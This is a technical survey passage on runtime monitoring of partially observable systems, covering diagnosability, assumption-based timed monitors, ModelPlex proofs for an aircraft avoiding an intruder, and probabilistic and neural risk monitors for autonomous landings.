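### Diagnosis, secrecy and knowledge

Bollig treats diagnosis as a question of knowledge, where an observer knows whatever the observations so far have established. A fault is diagnosable with delay D if, D steps after any occurrence of the fault, the observer knows that it has happened. Secrecy, which researchers call opacity, requires that the observer never know that a secret event has happened. For example, a system administrator may want outsiders to see ordinary logins but never be sure that someone has opened a confidential file.

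The engineer and the administrator have opposite aims, but their requirements are not exact opposites. A fault is undiagnosable if even one faulty run has a healthy match that lasts for ever, whereas a secret is opaque only if every run that contains it has a match. Lafortune and colleagues therefore describe opacity as a strong version of non-diagnosability. Opacity is also harder to check, because finding one matching pair does not settle the question. Bollig proves that checking it is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known.

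A certificate usually depends on the absence of a fault. Bollig proves that a single observer can detect every fault within D steps exactly when it can always confirm, in a run without faults, that no fault had occurred as of D steps earlier. After the pump with the cut-out reports a, b, a, the reports show that the bearing was sound when the pump first started, since otherwise c would have come in place of the second a, but they don't show that it is sound now. Even for a diagnosable fault, a monitor may establish the premise only for a moment in the past, so the certificate has to tolerate a fault that is up to D steps old.

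The equivalence fails when several observers work separately. In one of Bollig's examples, an error sends a signal to one of two observers. The observer that receives it can detect the error, but an observer that has received nothing can never rule out an error, because the signal may have gone to the other.

### What an assumption adds

The report c reveals a cracked bearing only because the model rules out c in healthy runs. A monitor with no model must allow for any continuation, which leaves many properties undecided for ever. Henzinger and Saraç's *Monitorability Under Assumptions* gives an example in which the hidden fact lies in the future. The property is that an acknowledgement follows every request. No monitor can ever give a verdict on it, because after any finite record the rest of the run could be all acknowledgements, which would make the property true, or all requests, which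 would make it false.

They then assume that if a second request comes before the first has been acknowledged, there will never be another acknowledgement. Two requests in a row now prove a violation. This makes the property monitorable under the assumption, meaning that every record the assumption allows has some continuation that leads to a verdict. The guarantee is modest because that continuation may never occur. If a server acknowledges each request promptly, the verdict stays at unknown, because two requests in a row could still come next.

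Stronger assumptions can even make a verdict impossible. In another of Henzinger and Saraç's examples, the property is "a never occurs, and from some point on only c occurs", and a single a refutes it. If the monitor assumes that a never occurs, that refutation is ruled out. Every record can then continue with b for ever, which violates the property, or with c for ever, which satisfies it.

### Assumptions with clocks

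*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to machines whose timing matters. The assumption is written as a timed automaton, a state model with clocks that limit when each event may occur. In one example, a healthy conveyor belt takes 8 to 10 time units to process an item, and a permanent fault that no sensor reports changes this to 7 to 9. A processing time of 7.5 units therefore reveals the fault, but 8.5 units is possible with or without it.

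Timestamps may be inexact, so each observation consists of a description of the event, a time interval and a count. The entry (stop, [8, 10], = 1) means that exactly one stop occurred between times 8 and 10. The entry (fault, [1, 11], ≥ 0) means that any number of faults, including none, may have occurred between times 1 and 11. The monitor uses the second kind of entry for events it cannot observe.

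Suppose the belt starts a task at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10. The task took 7 to 9 units, so the belt could be healthy or faulty. The next task starts between 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18, so it took 4 to 8 units. A healthy belt needs at least 8, so judging by this task alone, the belt could still be healthy. But the two tasks together prove a fault. A healthy belt could not have finished the first task before time 9, and according to the model it could not have started the second before 11 or finished it before 19, yet this belt stopped by 18.

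To reach such conclusions automatically, the monitor keeps the set of all model states and clock values that fit the observations. Because clock values vary continuously, it stores them as zones, which are sets defined by bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them. After each observation it updates the zones and makes three checks in order:

1. If no run that the assumption allows fits the observations, the verdict is "out of model".
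2. If none of the fitting runs violates the property, the verdict is "satisfied".
3. If none of the fitting runs satisfies the property, the verdict is "violated".

In all other cases the verdict is "unknown".

Cimatti and colleagues measured the gain on a sequence of ten events, each 50 to 100 time units after the one before. The property required the tenth event to come within 675 units of the first. If the eighth event comes 460 units after the first, the tenth will come by 660, so the monitor can return "satisfied" at once. If the eighth comes at 580, the tenth can't come before 680, so the monitor can return "violated" before the deadline passes.

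In 1,000 random runs, the monitor with the assumption reached a verdict before the tenth event in 522 runs, 204 of them by the eighth event. Without the assumption, the monitor did so in 33 runs, each time by detecting a violation at the ninth event. In 510 runs it had no verdict even after the tenth event, because it could not rule out a new sequence that would miss the deadline.

For the conveyor belt, they simulated 1,000 faulty runs in which every timestamp was uncertain by 2 units. The monitor often detected the fault early, including at the second observation in 93 runs, but the slowest detection took 77 observations. Detection could take even longer, because a faulty belt may take 8.5 units for every task, as a healthy belt could. The fault is therefore not diagnosable in the sense of Sampath and colleagues.

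Computing a verdict also takes time that the fallback may need. For a sequence of 100 events, 40 of them hidden, the monitor took 25 microseconds on average. In a scheduling example in which several jobs compete for two resources, the longest response time rose from 0.1 milliseconds with two jobs to 1.3 seconds with nine, as the model grew from 14 states to more than 14,000.

### When the assumption is wrong

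Cimatti and colleagues generated all the observed runs in these experiments from the assumption. The results therefore show how much a correct assumption helps, but not what happens when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the engineers overlooked that a healthy belt sometimes finishes a light item in 7.5 units. At the first such item, the monitor would return a conclusive "violated", although nothing is wrong with the belt. Without the assumption, it would have returned "unknown".

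The "out of model" verdict is the built-in safeguard against such errors. If an item takes 12 units, the time fits neither a healthy belt nor a faulty one in the model, so the monitor reports that the assumption has failed. It cannot do this for the light item, because 7.5 units fits the modelled fault. It would also miss a different fault that slowed every task to 9.5 units, because that is a normal time for a healthy belt. Adding more kinds of fault to the model can weaken the safeguard, because more observations then fit the model.

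Even when a contradiction appears, it may come late. Suppose the eighth event in the sequence of ten comes at 460 and the monitor returns "satisfied". The ninth comes at 555, but the tenth takes longer than the assumed maximum of 100 units. The monitor can withdraw its verdict only after 655, less than 20 units before the deadline. If the ninth event is hidden, a delay may leave no contradiction at all. For example, a gap of 130 units followed by one of 60 breaks the assumption, but two ordinary gaps could also total 190.

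The fallback can prevent evidence of a wrong assumption from arriving. Suppose Henzinger and Saraç's assumption is wrong because a server acknowledges requests in batches. The monitor reports a violation at the second request. A later acknowledgement would reveal the mistake, but it never arrives if the client has disconnected in response to the alarm.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) gives an example that shows how verdicts can depend on an assumption to different degrees. A monitor adds up the last three readings of a computer's load and checks that the total does not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but is assumed to be between 1 and 5. The next readings are 4, 5 and 7. At the third reading, the total is at most 5 + 4 + 5 = 14, so the monitor reports that the limit holds. At the fourth, the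 missing value drops out of the sum, and the total of 16 exceeds the limit whatever the first reading was.

If the missing reading was 7, the total at the third reading was also 16 and the monitor's verdict was false. No later reading can reveal this, because the missing value no longer affects any total. The load of 7 at the fourth reading shows that values above 5 occur, which is a reason to doubt the assumption, but it does not contradict it, because the assumption is only about the first reading.

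Engineers can apply the two-copy test to the assumption itself by treating its failure as the hidden fault. The test searches for two endless runs of the machine, one in which the assumption fails and one in which it holds, that produce the same observations. If no such pair exists and the machine meets the test's own premises, every failure will eventually produce observations that could not occur if the assumption had held. The search requires a model of how the machine behaves after the assumption fails, and the result covers only the failures in that model.

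## A verified aircraft manoeuvre with an uncertain intruder speed

A model made of separate events does not suit an aircraft, because its position and speed change continuously and sensors report them with errors. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) worked out what a monitor must check in such a case for a safety proof to apply to the real flight. Their example is an aircraft that has to avoid an intruder whose speed it knows only approximately. The method extends *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), which derives monitors from proofs.

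### From a proof to a monitor

A ModelPlex monitor checks whether the machine still behaves like the model in the proof. As long as it does, the proof covers what the machine does next. A monitor that checked only the safety condition, for example that a car stays at least one foot from other cars, would raise its alarm too late for a fallback.

ModelPlex's running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank can hold an amount m and currently holds x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the net inflow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The proof requires f to be at most (m − x)/ε, so that the water cannot fill the remaining space before the next decision. The monitor compares two successive samples. With a plus sign for values at the later sample and t⁺ for the time between them, it checks that

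−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

The first condition concerns the controller's choice, the second the physics and the third the timing. Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and contains 8, and the controller decides every 2 seconds, so it may let in up to 1 litre per second. If it chooses 0.5 litres per second and the tank contains 9 litres a second later instead of the expected 8.5, the monitor raises an alarm although the tank is not full.

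To derive such conditions, Mitsch and Platzer use a logic with two kinds of statement about a model α. As Platzer explains, [α]P means that P is true after every run of the model, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. A safety proof establishes a statement of the form [α]P, because every run must end safely. The monitor starts from a statement of the form ⟨α⟩P, namely that at least one run of the model leads from the previous sample to the current one.

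That statement contains differential equations, which would take too long to solve during operation, so the theorem prover KeYmaera X simplifies it in advance until only arithmetic remains. The prover removes any conditions it can show are always true. The remaining conditions become the monitor, which only has to insert the measured numbers.

ModelPlex provides three such monitors. The model monitor compares successive samples, as in the tank example. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators. The prediction monitor checks whether a command would remain safe until the next cycle even if the physics differed from the model by a bounded amount.

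### Two aircraft

In the 2018 example, the controlled aircraft flies at a constant speed v_o and can fly straight or circle. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed v_i. In the model, the intruder is x units ahead of the controlled aircraft and y units to its left, and θ is the angle between their headings. The certified property is that the two aircraft are never at the same point, so x² + y² > 0.

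At each decision, the controller may choose straight flight only if

S = v_i x sin θ − (v_i cos θ − v_o) y > v_o + v_i

S is the relative speed of the two aircraft multiplied by the distance at which they will pass, so it stays constant while both fly straight and would be 0 at a collision. Since the relative speed cannot exceed v_o + v_i, the test guarantees that they pass more than one unit apart. Circling has a similar test, using another quantity that stays constant during the turn. A manoeuvre that has passed its test will therefore keep passing it if the speeds are known exactly.

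Suppose the controlled aircraft flies at speed 1. The intruder is 4 units ahead and y units to the left, flying to the right across the aircraft's path. Then S is y − 4v_i, and the test becomes y > 1 + 5v_i. If the intruder's speed is 0.5, the controller may fly straight on when y is more than 3.5.

The equations for circling flight have no simple solution that a monitor could compare with the measured path. Mitsch and Platzer therefore check only the quantities the proof relies on. During straight flight, the monitor checks that S and the angle θ have not changed, and it allows departures from the predicted path that change neither.

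### Some speed for the monitor, every speed for the controller

Now suppose a sensor reports the intruder's speed with an error of at most Δ. If the reading is v̂, the true speed v lies between v̂ − Δ and v̂ + Δ, so the controller's test has to succeed for every speed in that range. With a reading of 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the intruder may be flying at up to 0.6, and the test in the example requires y to be more than 4. If y is 3.8 and the true speed is 0.5, the controller has to refuse straight flight that it could have allowed with an exact reading.

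The monitor has a different task, which is to judge whether the readings are compatible with the model. It checks whether the model, started from some speed within Δ of the first reading, can produce the second reading:

∃v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ]: ⟨α⟩ ∃v⁺ Υ⁺

Here α is one cycle of the model, which consists of a control choice based on v̂, a fixed period of flight and a new reading within Δ of the true speed. Υ⁺ means that the variables have their values at the next sample, and ∃v⁺ leaves the true speed at that sample unspecified. Since the intruder flies at a constant speed in the model, the prover derives from this formula that successive readings may differ by at most 2Δ.

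A reading of 0.45 followed by one of 0.58 is normal for an intruder at 0.5. The first reading also allows a speed of 0.35, which could not produce the second. A monitor that required every speed in the range to be consistent with the next reading would raise an alarm here and at almost every other sample. A controller that accepted a manoeuvre because it was safe for some speed in the range would make the opposite mistake. It might fly straight on because an intruder at 0.4 would be no danger, when the real speed was 0.6.

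Mitsch and Platzer call the requirement on the controller contraction safety. Let J be the proof's invariant, a condition that implies safety and that every cycle of the model preserves. The controller is contraction-safe if

(∀v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ]: J) → [α] (∀v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ]: J)

Before the flight, engineers prove that if J holds for every speed the current reading allows, then after any run of the cycle J holds for every speed the new reading allows.

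The first of the two main theorems combines this proof with the monitor. Suppose that the controller is contraction-safe, that J holds for every speed within Δ of the first reading, and that both readings are within Δ of the truth. If the monitor's check succeeds, J holds for the true speed at the second reading:

(∀v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ]: J) ∧ (∃v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ]: ⟨α⟩ ∃v⁺ Υ⁺) ⇒ J at the next sample

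The monitor only has to find a speed for which the observed step is a possible run of the model, and this need not be the true speed. Contraction safety then guarantees J for every speed near the new reading, including the true one.

Actuators can be uncertain too, for example when a car's wheels slip and it accelerates less than its controller intended. The controller can measure the shortfall only afterwards, from the change in speed. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor checks whether the motion could have resulted from an actuator effect that differs from the command by no more than a stated amount. In the aircraft example, this allows for a turn slightly different from the one the pilot selected.

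### Drift that neighbouring readings hide

A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a slow change. Each reading may differ from the previous one by 2Δ, and the true speed may differ from the first and last readings by another Δ each. After n steps, the true speed may therefore have changed by as much as

2Δn + Δ + Δ = 2Δ(n + 1)

without an alarm, even though the model's intruder never changes speed. With Δ = 0.1, the limit after 19 steps is 4.0, which is eight times the speed of an intruder that started at 0.5. The first theorem still applies, because each new reading limits the true speed at that moment. But the monitor would not detect that the intruder was breaking the premise of constant speed, and a controller that had to allow for the whole possible drift could hardly move.

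The remedy is to keep the limits set by earlier readings. If the speed is constant, it must lie within Δ of every reading so far, so the monitor can carry forward the range that all of them allow. This is the set-based method of inference applied to a continuous quantity. Take three readings of a supposedly constant speed, with Δ = 0.1:

| Reading | Speeds this reading allows | Speeds all readings so far allow |
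|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35–0.55 | 0.35–0.55 |
| 0.58 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.48–0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60–0.80 | none |

The readings differ by 0.13 and then by 0.12, both below 0.2, so a monitor that compares consecutive readings raises no alarm. The monitor that carries the range forward raises one at the third reading, because no constant speed fits all three.

Mitsch and Platzer store the range as two limits, l and u, on the difference between the true speed and the latest reading. When a new reading arrives, the limits become

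l = max(−Δ, v̂_old − v̂_new + l_old)
u = min(Δ, v̂_old − v̂_new + u_old)

At the start, l is −0.1 and u is 0.1. The reading of 0.58 leaves l at −0.1 and lowers u to −0.03, so the range is 0.48 to 0.55. The reading of 0.70 would lower u to −0.15, below l, so no possible speed remains. For a quantity that changes in a known way, the formula adds the predicted change to both limits. The range never widens, and random variation in the readings usually narrows it.

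The second main theorem has the same form as the first, with the carried range in place of the full error range:

(∀v ∈ [v̂ + l, v̂ + u]: J) ∧ (∃v ∈ [v̂ + l, v̂ + u]: ⟨α′⟩ ∃v⁺ Υ⁺) ⇒ J at the next sample

α′ is the cycle α followed by the update of the limits, and the controller now has to be contraction-safe for the carried range.

A narrower speed range also makes the controller less conservative. In the crossing example, suppose y is 4.1 and the first reading is 0.5. The intruder's speed is then at most 0.6, so flying straight requires y to be more than 4, and the controller may do so. The sensor then reads 0.6, which is still possible if the true speed is 0.5. On its own, this reading allows speeds up to 0.7, which would require y to be about 4.5. The controller would have to stop flying straight although nothing had changed. Together, the two readings allow only speeds from 0.5 to 0.6,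 so the controller may continue.

This advantage depends more heavily on the premise that the speed is constant. Suppose the intruder accelerates gently from 0.50 to 0.55 and then to 0.62, while the sensor reads 0.45, 0.58 and 0.62. Every reading is within 0.1 of the true speed, and all three are compatible with a constant speed between 0.52 and 0.55. A monitor that used only these readings would raise no alarm, and the controller would rely on a range that excluded the current speed of 0.62. The last reading alone allows speeds from 0.52 to 0.72, which include it. Mitsch and Platzer's proof of the second theorem assumes that the true value lies in the carried range. An accurate sensor guarantees this only if the speed has also followed the model since the first reading.

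An alarm does not always identify which premise failed. The readings 0.45, 0.58 and 0.70 could come from an accelerating intruder and a good sensor, or from a steady intruder and a sensor whose error exceeded 0.1. Mitsch and Platzer state that their monitors can distinguish uncertainty in a system's own sensors and actuators from unsafe surroundings. This holds for errors within the modelled bounds, which cause no alarm if the rest of the model is right, but a larger sensor error can produce the same readings as an accelerating intruder.

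### Size and accuracy of the monitors

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the water tank and for existing models of train control, road traffic control and a ground robot. The table gives the results for the versions with sensor error. Size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the finished formula.

| Model | Monitor size | Time to derive | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
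| Water tank | 100 | 6 s | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train control | 206 | 25 s | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Road traffic control | 877 | 108 s | not simulated | not simulated |
| Ground robot | 10,980 | 1,906 s | not simulated | not simulated |

The times include checking the safety proof. Those for the tank and the train come from an earlier version of the paper, in which their formulas were longer, with 302 and 1,479 operators. The robot's formula is so large partly because Mitsch and Platzer stopped the automatic simplification after two minutes. More than half of the robot's 32 minutes went on eliminating "some" and "every" from the formula, and the time this takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. All of this work is done before the machine goes into service. During operation, the time to evaluate a monitor grows only in proportion to its size, so an ordinary processor should be able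 to handle even the robot's formula.

Mitsch and Platzer injected random actuator disturbances into the simulations and recorded when they occurred. The results are averages over 100 runs of 50 control cycles each. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. Precision and recall here describe the steps without an alarm, whereas in most studies of detectors they describe the alarms. The tank monitor's precision of 0.94 means that 6% of the steps it accepted contained a disturbance, and its recall of 0.93 means that it raised false alarms at 7% of the undisturbed steps.

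These figures do not determine the share of disturbances that the monitor detected, which also depends on how common disturbances were. Over 1,000 steps, a monitor with the tank's precision and recall would have missed about 53 disturbances if 100 steps contained one, and about 30 if 500 did.

A missed disturbance isn't necessarily dangerous. If sensor error can explain it, the step is still consistent with the model, and contraction safety covers every true value near the reading. The false alarms may come partly from the derivation, since the prover may replace a condition with a stricter one that is easier to evaluate. The simulation drew a random sensor error independently at each step, so the results provide little evidence about a sensor that always errs in the same direction.

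The program that evaluates a correct formula must also be correct. Computers round numbers, so ModelPlex represents each number by an interval that is certain to contain it. This can make the monitor stricter but never too lenient. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes tools that translate a verified model into machine code and prove that the translation is correct. The developers tested the resulting code on a small ground robot and in a simulator.

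### What the fallback guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer prove one theorem about fallbacks for wrong control choices and another for physics that departs from the model. The guarantee for control choices is strong because the monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuators, while J still holds. If the command fails the check, the system substitutes a fallback command that the verified controller could have chosen. J then still holds at the next cycle, provided the physics follows the model until then.

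The monitor can detect a departure from the modelled physics only after it has happened. Suppose the aircraft was in state μ when its behaviour last agreed with the model, and is in an unexpected state ν at the next sample. The theorem shows that a fallback command given in μ would preserve J if the aircraft then moved as the model predicts. But the real fallback starts from ν, where J may already be false.

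The prediction monitor closes this gap if engineers can bound the departure. It accepts a command only if J would hold until the next cycle even under the worst disturbance within that bound, so the fallback always starts from a state in which J holds. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer note that without such a bound, the fallback can only reduce the danger as early as possible and cannot guarantee safety.

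The patent *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021) shows both cases in a simulation of the water tank, where the controller acts every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller set an inflow too high for the remaining space. The controller monitor detected the error before the command took effect, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the tank filled slightly faster than the model predicted. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commands were correct. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the tank safe only because the disturbance had been small.

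An aircraft has no fallback like draining the tank, because it cannot stop in the air. If neither straight flight nor circling passes its test, the model has no further runs, and any statement about every run is trivially true. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the pilot will always have a safe manoeuvre. If the speeds are known exactly, the pilot can at least continue the current manoeuvre. But both tests may fail at once if the intruder turns or a new reading widens the range of possible speeds. A certificate for a real aircraft would also need a proof that at least one manoeuvre is always available.

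### Errors larger than Δ

The aircraft example treats only the intruder's speed as uncertain. It assumes exact positions and headings, from which a computer could calculate the speed without a speed sensor. Mitsch and Platzer state that the theorems extend to several uncertain quantities at once, which a real system would need. The model also requires the intruder to keep flying straight until the next sample. The monitor can check this afterwards, but it cannot verify in advance that the other pilot will keep to the protocol. Because the monitor is set-based, it also does not account for which speeds in the range are more likely.

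No part of the method checks that the sensor's error stays within Δ. Suppose the sensor reads 0.28, 0.33 and 0.31 in quick succession. With Δ = 0.1, all three readings are compatible with any constant speed from 0.23 to 0.38. If the crossing intruder is at y = 3, the controller is allowed to fly straight on, because even at the highest of these speeds, y only has to be more than 2.9. But if the sensor is faulty and reads about 0.44 too low, the intruder is flying at 0.75, and flying straight on will put both aircraft at the same point after 4 units of time.

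A correctly working sensor and an intruder at 0.3 could produce the same three readings, so the speed readings alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Readings that scatter too widely would eventually leave no single speed consistent with all of them and cause an alarm, but a constant offset never does.

A larger Δ would cover larger errors but make the controller more conservative. To allow for an offset of 0.44, engineers could set Δ to 0.5. With a reading of 0.3, the controller would then have to allow for an intruder speed of 0.8 and could fly straight only if y were more than 5. A check that compares successive readings would also raise no alarm unless they differed by more than 1.0.

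Mitsch and Platzer suggest satisfying the premise with sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to detect faults and correct outliers. For example, a radar track of the intruder's positions would show that its speed was 0.75 units of distance per unit of time, not 0.3. The certificate would then depend on the radar's error bound and on the two sensors not failing in the same way.

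## Estimating the risk of a landing when ground traffic is seen poorly

A certificate for an automatic landing depends on the premise that no ground vehicle will come too close to the aircraft. A purely set-based monitor would rarely establish this, because a maintenance vehicle waiting beside the runway could always drive onto it. Skurka and colleagues therefore use a monitor that estimates the probability that a vehicle will come within a minimum distance of the aircraft. In their example, vehicles may cross the runway as an autonomous aircraft descends, and the aircraft's cameras sometimes report a vehicle in the wrong place. The aircraft breaks off the landing if the estimated probability exceeds a threshold.

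### A hidden Markov model of the runway

A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves step by step between a finite number of states, which the monitor cannot see. It specifies the probability of each starting state, the probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, and the probability O(s, z) of observing z in state s. In the landing example, a state combines the aircraft's distance from the runway with the vehicles' true positions, and an observation contains the positions the cameras report.

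The model rests on the premise that the next state depends only on the current one. A driver who has waited for several minutes may be more likely to set off than one who has just arrived, and the model can represent this only if the state includes the waiting time.

The monitor updates its belief b by forward filtering. It uses the transition probabilities to predict the next state, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation:

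b′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σ P(s, s′) b(s) / (the same expression summed over all s′)

Here Σ sums over all previous states s. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) applies this to a small version of the landing. A vehicle starts to the right of the runway and, in one step, stays there or drives onto the runway, each with probability 1/2. The cameras then report that it is on the runway. At this distance, they give that report with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is on the runway and 1/3 if it is still on the right.

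| Vehicle's position | Predicted | Chance of the report | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the runway | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 |
| On the runway | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 |

One step later, the aircraft is closer and the cameras are more accurate. If they now report the vehicle on the left, beyond the runway, the probability that it is still on the runway falls to about 0.0001.

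### An average that fits no single landing

The monitor then uses its belief to average the risk r(s) of each state s, the probability of a violation within a horizon of h steps. Suppose that after the first camera report the risk is 0.02 with the vehicle on the right and 0.20 with the vehicle on the runway. The expected risk is then

R = 4/13 × 0.02 + 9/13 × 0.20 ≈ 0.145

Skurka and colleagues call a monitor ideal if it minimizes the mean squared error between the risk it reports and the risk of the true state. A monitor that reports the expected risk does this. In the example, reporting the expected risk of 0.145 gives a mean squared error of 0.0069, while reporting 0.20 gives 0.0100 and reporting 0.02 gives 0.0224.

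Yet none of these landings has a true risk of 0.145, which is only the average: about 14.5% of them would end in a violation. With an alarm threshold of 0.15, the aircraft would continue every time the monitor received these observations, including the 9 cases in 13 where the vehicle was on the runway and the risk was 0.20. Squared error also penalizes underestimates and equally large overestimates the same, although an underestimate is far more dangerous during a landing. A designer can lower the threshold to compensate, but the aircraft will then abandon more landings.

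### The highest risk within a range of models

The calculation requires exact probabilities, but nobody knows exactly how often a driver crosses without permission. Skurka and colleagues therefore use interval models, which give a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. An interval model represents every ordinary model whose probabilities lie within the limits. The monitor reports the highest expected risk that any of these models gives for the observations so far.

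Their example has three states. A violation occurs if the system reaches s₂, and the horizon is one step:

- s₀, observed as blue, leads to s₁ with probability 0.7 to 0.9 and to s₂ with probability 0.1 to 0.3
- s₁, observed as orange, leads to s₀ or back to s₁ with probability 0.5 each
- s₂, observed as orange, leads only to itself

The monitor observes blue and then orange, so the system must have started in s₀ and is now in s₁ or s₂. The risk is 1 in s₂ and 0 in s₁, because s₁ cannot reach s₂ in one step. The expected risk therefore equals the probability of s₂, which is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the monitor reports the upper bound, 0.3.

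Another orange observation would make s₂ more likely, because a system in s₁ would have returned to blue half the time. The expected risk would then be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18 at the lower limit and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46 at the upper limit. The difference between them would grow from 0.20 to 0.28, so further observations do not always reduce the effect of an uncertain model.

Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its estimate is never below that of the ideal monitor. They prove that an interval monitor is cautious if the true system is one of the models within the intervals. The monitor reports the maximum over these models, which cannot be lower than the value for any one of them. If the true probability of moving from s₀ to s₂ were 0.4, the lemma would not apply, and after blue and orange the monitor would report 0.3 when the expected risk was 0.4. The observations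 would not reveal the error, because blue followed by orange is possible under both values. Even when the condition holds, the monitor is cautious only relative to the ideal monitor, which can itself underestimate the risk of a particular landing.

### Finding the maximum in time

An interval model contains infinitely many ordinary models, so a monitor cannot try them all. The solution comes from Junges and colleagues' work on Markov decision processes, in which some steps depend on a choice with no known probability, such as whether a driver obeys an instruction to wait. Their monitor calculates the risk under the choices that make it highest.

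Forward filtering becomes difficult in such models because each possible choice can lead to a different belief. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states for which the monitor must keep 2ⁿ beliefs. With n = 20, a model with 41 states requires more than a million beliefs. The monitor also cannot safely discard states with small probabilities, because a later observation may be possible only in one of them.

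They avoid the problem by building a larger model that contains a copy of every state for each observation so far. From the last copy of each state s, the process ends in "violation" with probability r(s) and otherwise in "no violation". Any path that contradicts an observation goes back to the start. The highest probability of ending in "violation" is then the required risk, and a standard optimisation method finds it in polynomial time.

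In the three-state example with blue, orange and orange, suppose the process moves from s₀ to s₂, and so ends in "violation", with probability 0.3. With probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 it returns to s₀, which contradicts the second orange, so it starts again. The total probability V of ending in "violation" satisfies V = 0.3 + 0.35V, which gives 0.46, as before.

Skurka and colleagues treat an interval as a choice of this kind, made by an opponent who maximizes the risk, so handling intervals requires no new algorithm.

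Junges and colleagues allowed their monitors one second per observation. On a landing model with about 20,000 states and a complicated sensor, forward filtering exceeded this limit on all 50 test sequences. The larger-model method took 0.09 seconds on average after 100 observations, and at most 0.16. With a simpler sensor, forward filtering succeeded on every sequence and was faster. The larger model also grows with the number of observations.

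### Learning the intervals

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs in which the true states are visible. Engineers have to supply the list of states and possible transitions, for example from the laws of motion. Each interval starts out very wide. If a state occurs N times in the new data and a particular transition follows k times, both limits move towards the observed frequency:

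new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N)

The number n sets the weight of the old interval. If the new frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the method uses a smaller n so that the interval adjusts faster to the conflicting data.

Suppose the interval for a transition probability starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with n = 10, and the transition follows 18 of 90 visits. The new limits are 18.1/100 = 0.181 and 27.9/100 = 0.279, so the interval contains the true probability if it is 0.2. But if the transition happens to follow only 10 of the 90 visits, the interval is 0.101 to 0.199 and excludes 0.2. If the transition leads to a dangerous state, the monitor may then underestimate the risk.

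The upper limit falls below the true value in about 2% of samples of 90 visits, but in more than a quarter of samples of 990 visits. This share rises because the interval narrows faster than the random error in the frequency. The shortfall is usually small at 990 visits, but the condition of the cautiousness lemma still fails. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, but not that they contain those probabilities after a finite number of samples.

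A second procedure adds simulation runs where the model leaves the risk too uncertain. For each of a set of test sequences, it calculates the lowest and highest risk that the intervals allow. If the difference is too large, it starts new runs from states that could have produced the observations in that sequence. It stops once the average difference is below a chosen limit. In a coarse model of two robots that must avoid colliding, this reduced the monitor's average distance from the ideal estimate from 0.075 to 0.047. For the landing, the distance fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

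The intervals mattered more. Skurka and colleagues also trained ordinary hidden Markov models, which use the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. In another version of the robot model, these models underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, usually by a small amount, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. They then built a model with 15 sections, each reached less often in simulation than the one before. The ordinary models had few samples from the rarest sections and sometimes gave a low risk for very dangerous sequences. The interval monitor overestimated the risk there because its intervals had stayed wide.

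### Neural networks in place of a model

A monitor can also learn to predict danger directly from observations. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, trained neural networks to predict whether a system would reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. They assumed deterministic dynamics, so each state has only one possible future and a simulation can label that state safe or unsafe.

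One version of the monitor predicts a verdict directly from recent observations. The other uses one network to reconstruct the hidden states and a second to classify them. Cairoli and colleagues trained the two networks together at the end, so that the classifier adjusted to the first network's errors. They used conformal prediction, the family of methods behind calibrated alarm thresholds, to produce sets of verdicts that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. A further rule rejects predictions that look unreliable.

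The monitors were tested on six simulated systems. One was a helicopter controller with 28 variables, of which the monitor received only a noisy altitude reading. The two-network version was right in 99.84% of 10,000 cases, and the rule rejected 4% of the predictions, including all 16 errors. An inverted pendulum was harder, because the monitor received only a noisy energy reading. The two-network version was right in 98.4% of cases, and the rule caught 81 of the 91 dangers the monitor had missed. A prediction took less than a microsecond, and the reliability check took up to 2 milliseconds.

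The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable cases, but successive readings from one run are not exchangeable. Cairoli and colleagues found that the prediction sets still contained the correct verdict about as often as intended. However, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so a monitor that meets a 95% target overall may do much worse on rare dangerous ones.

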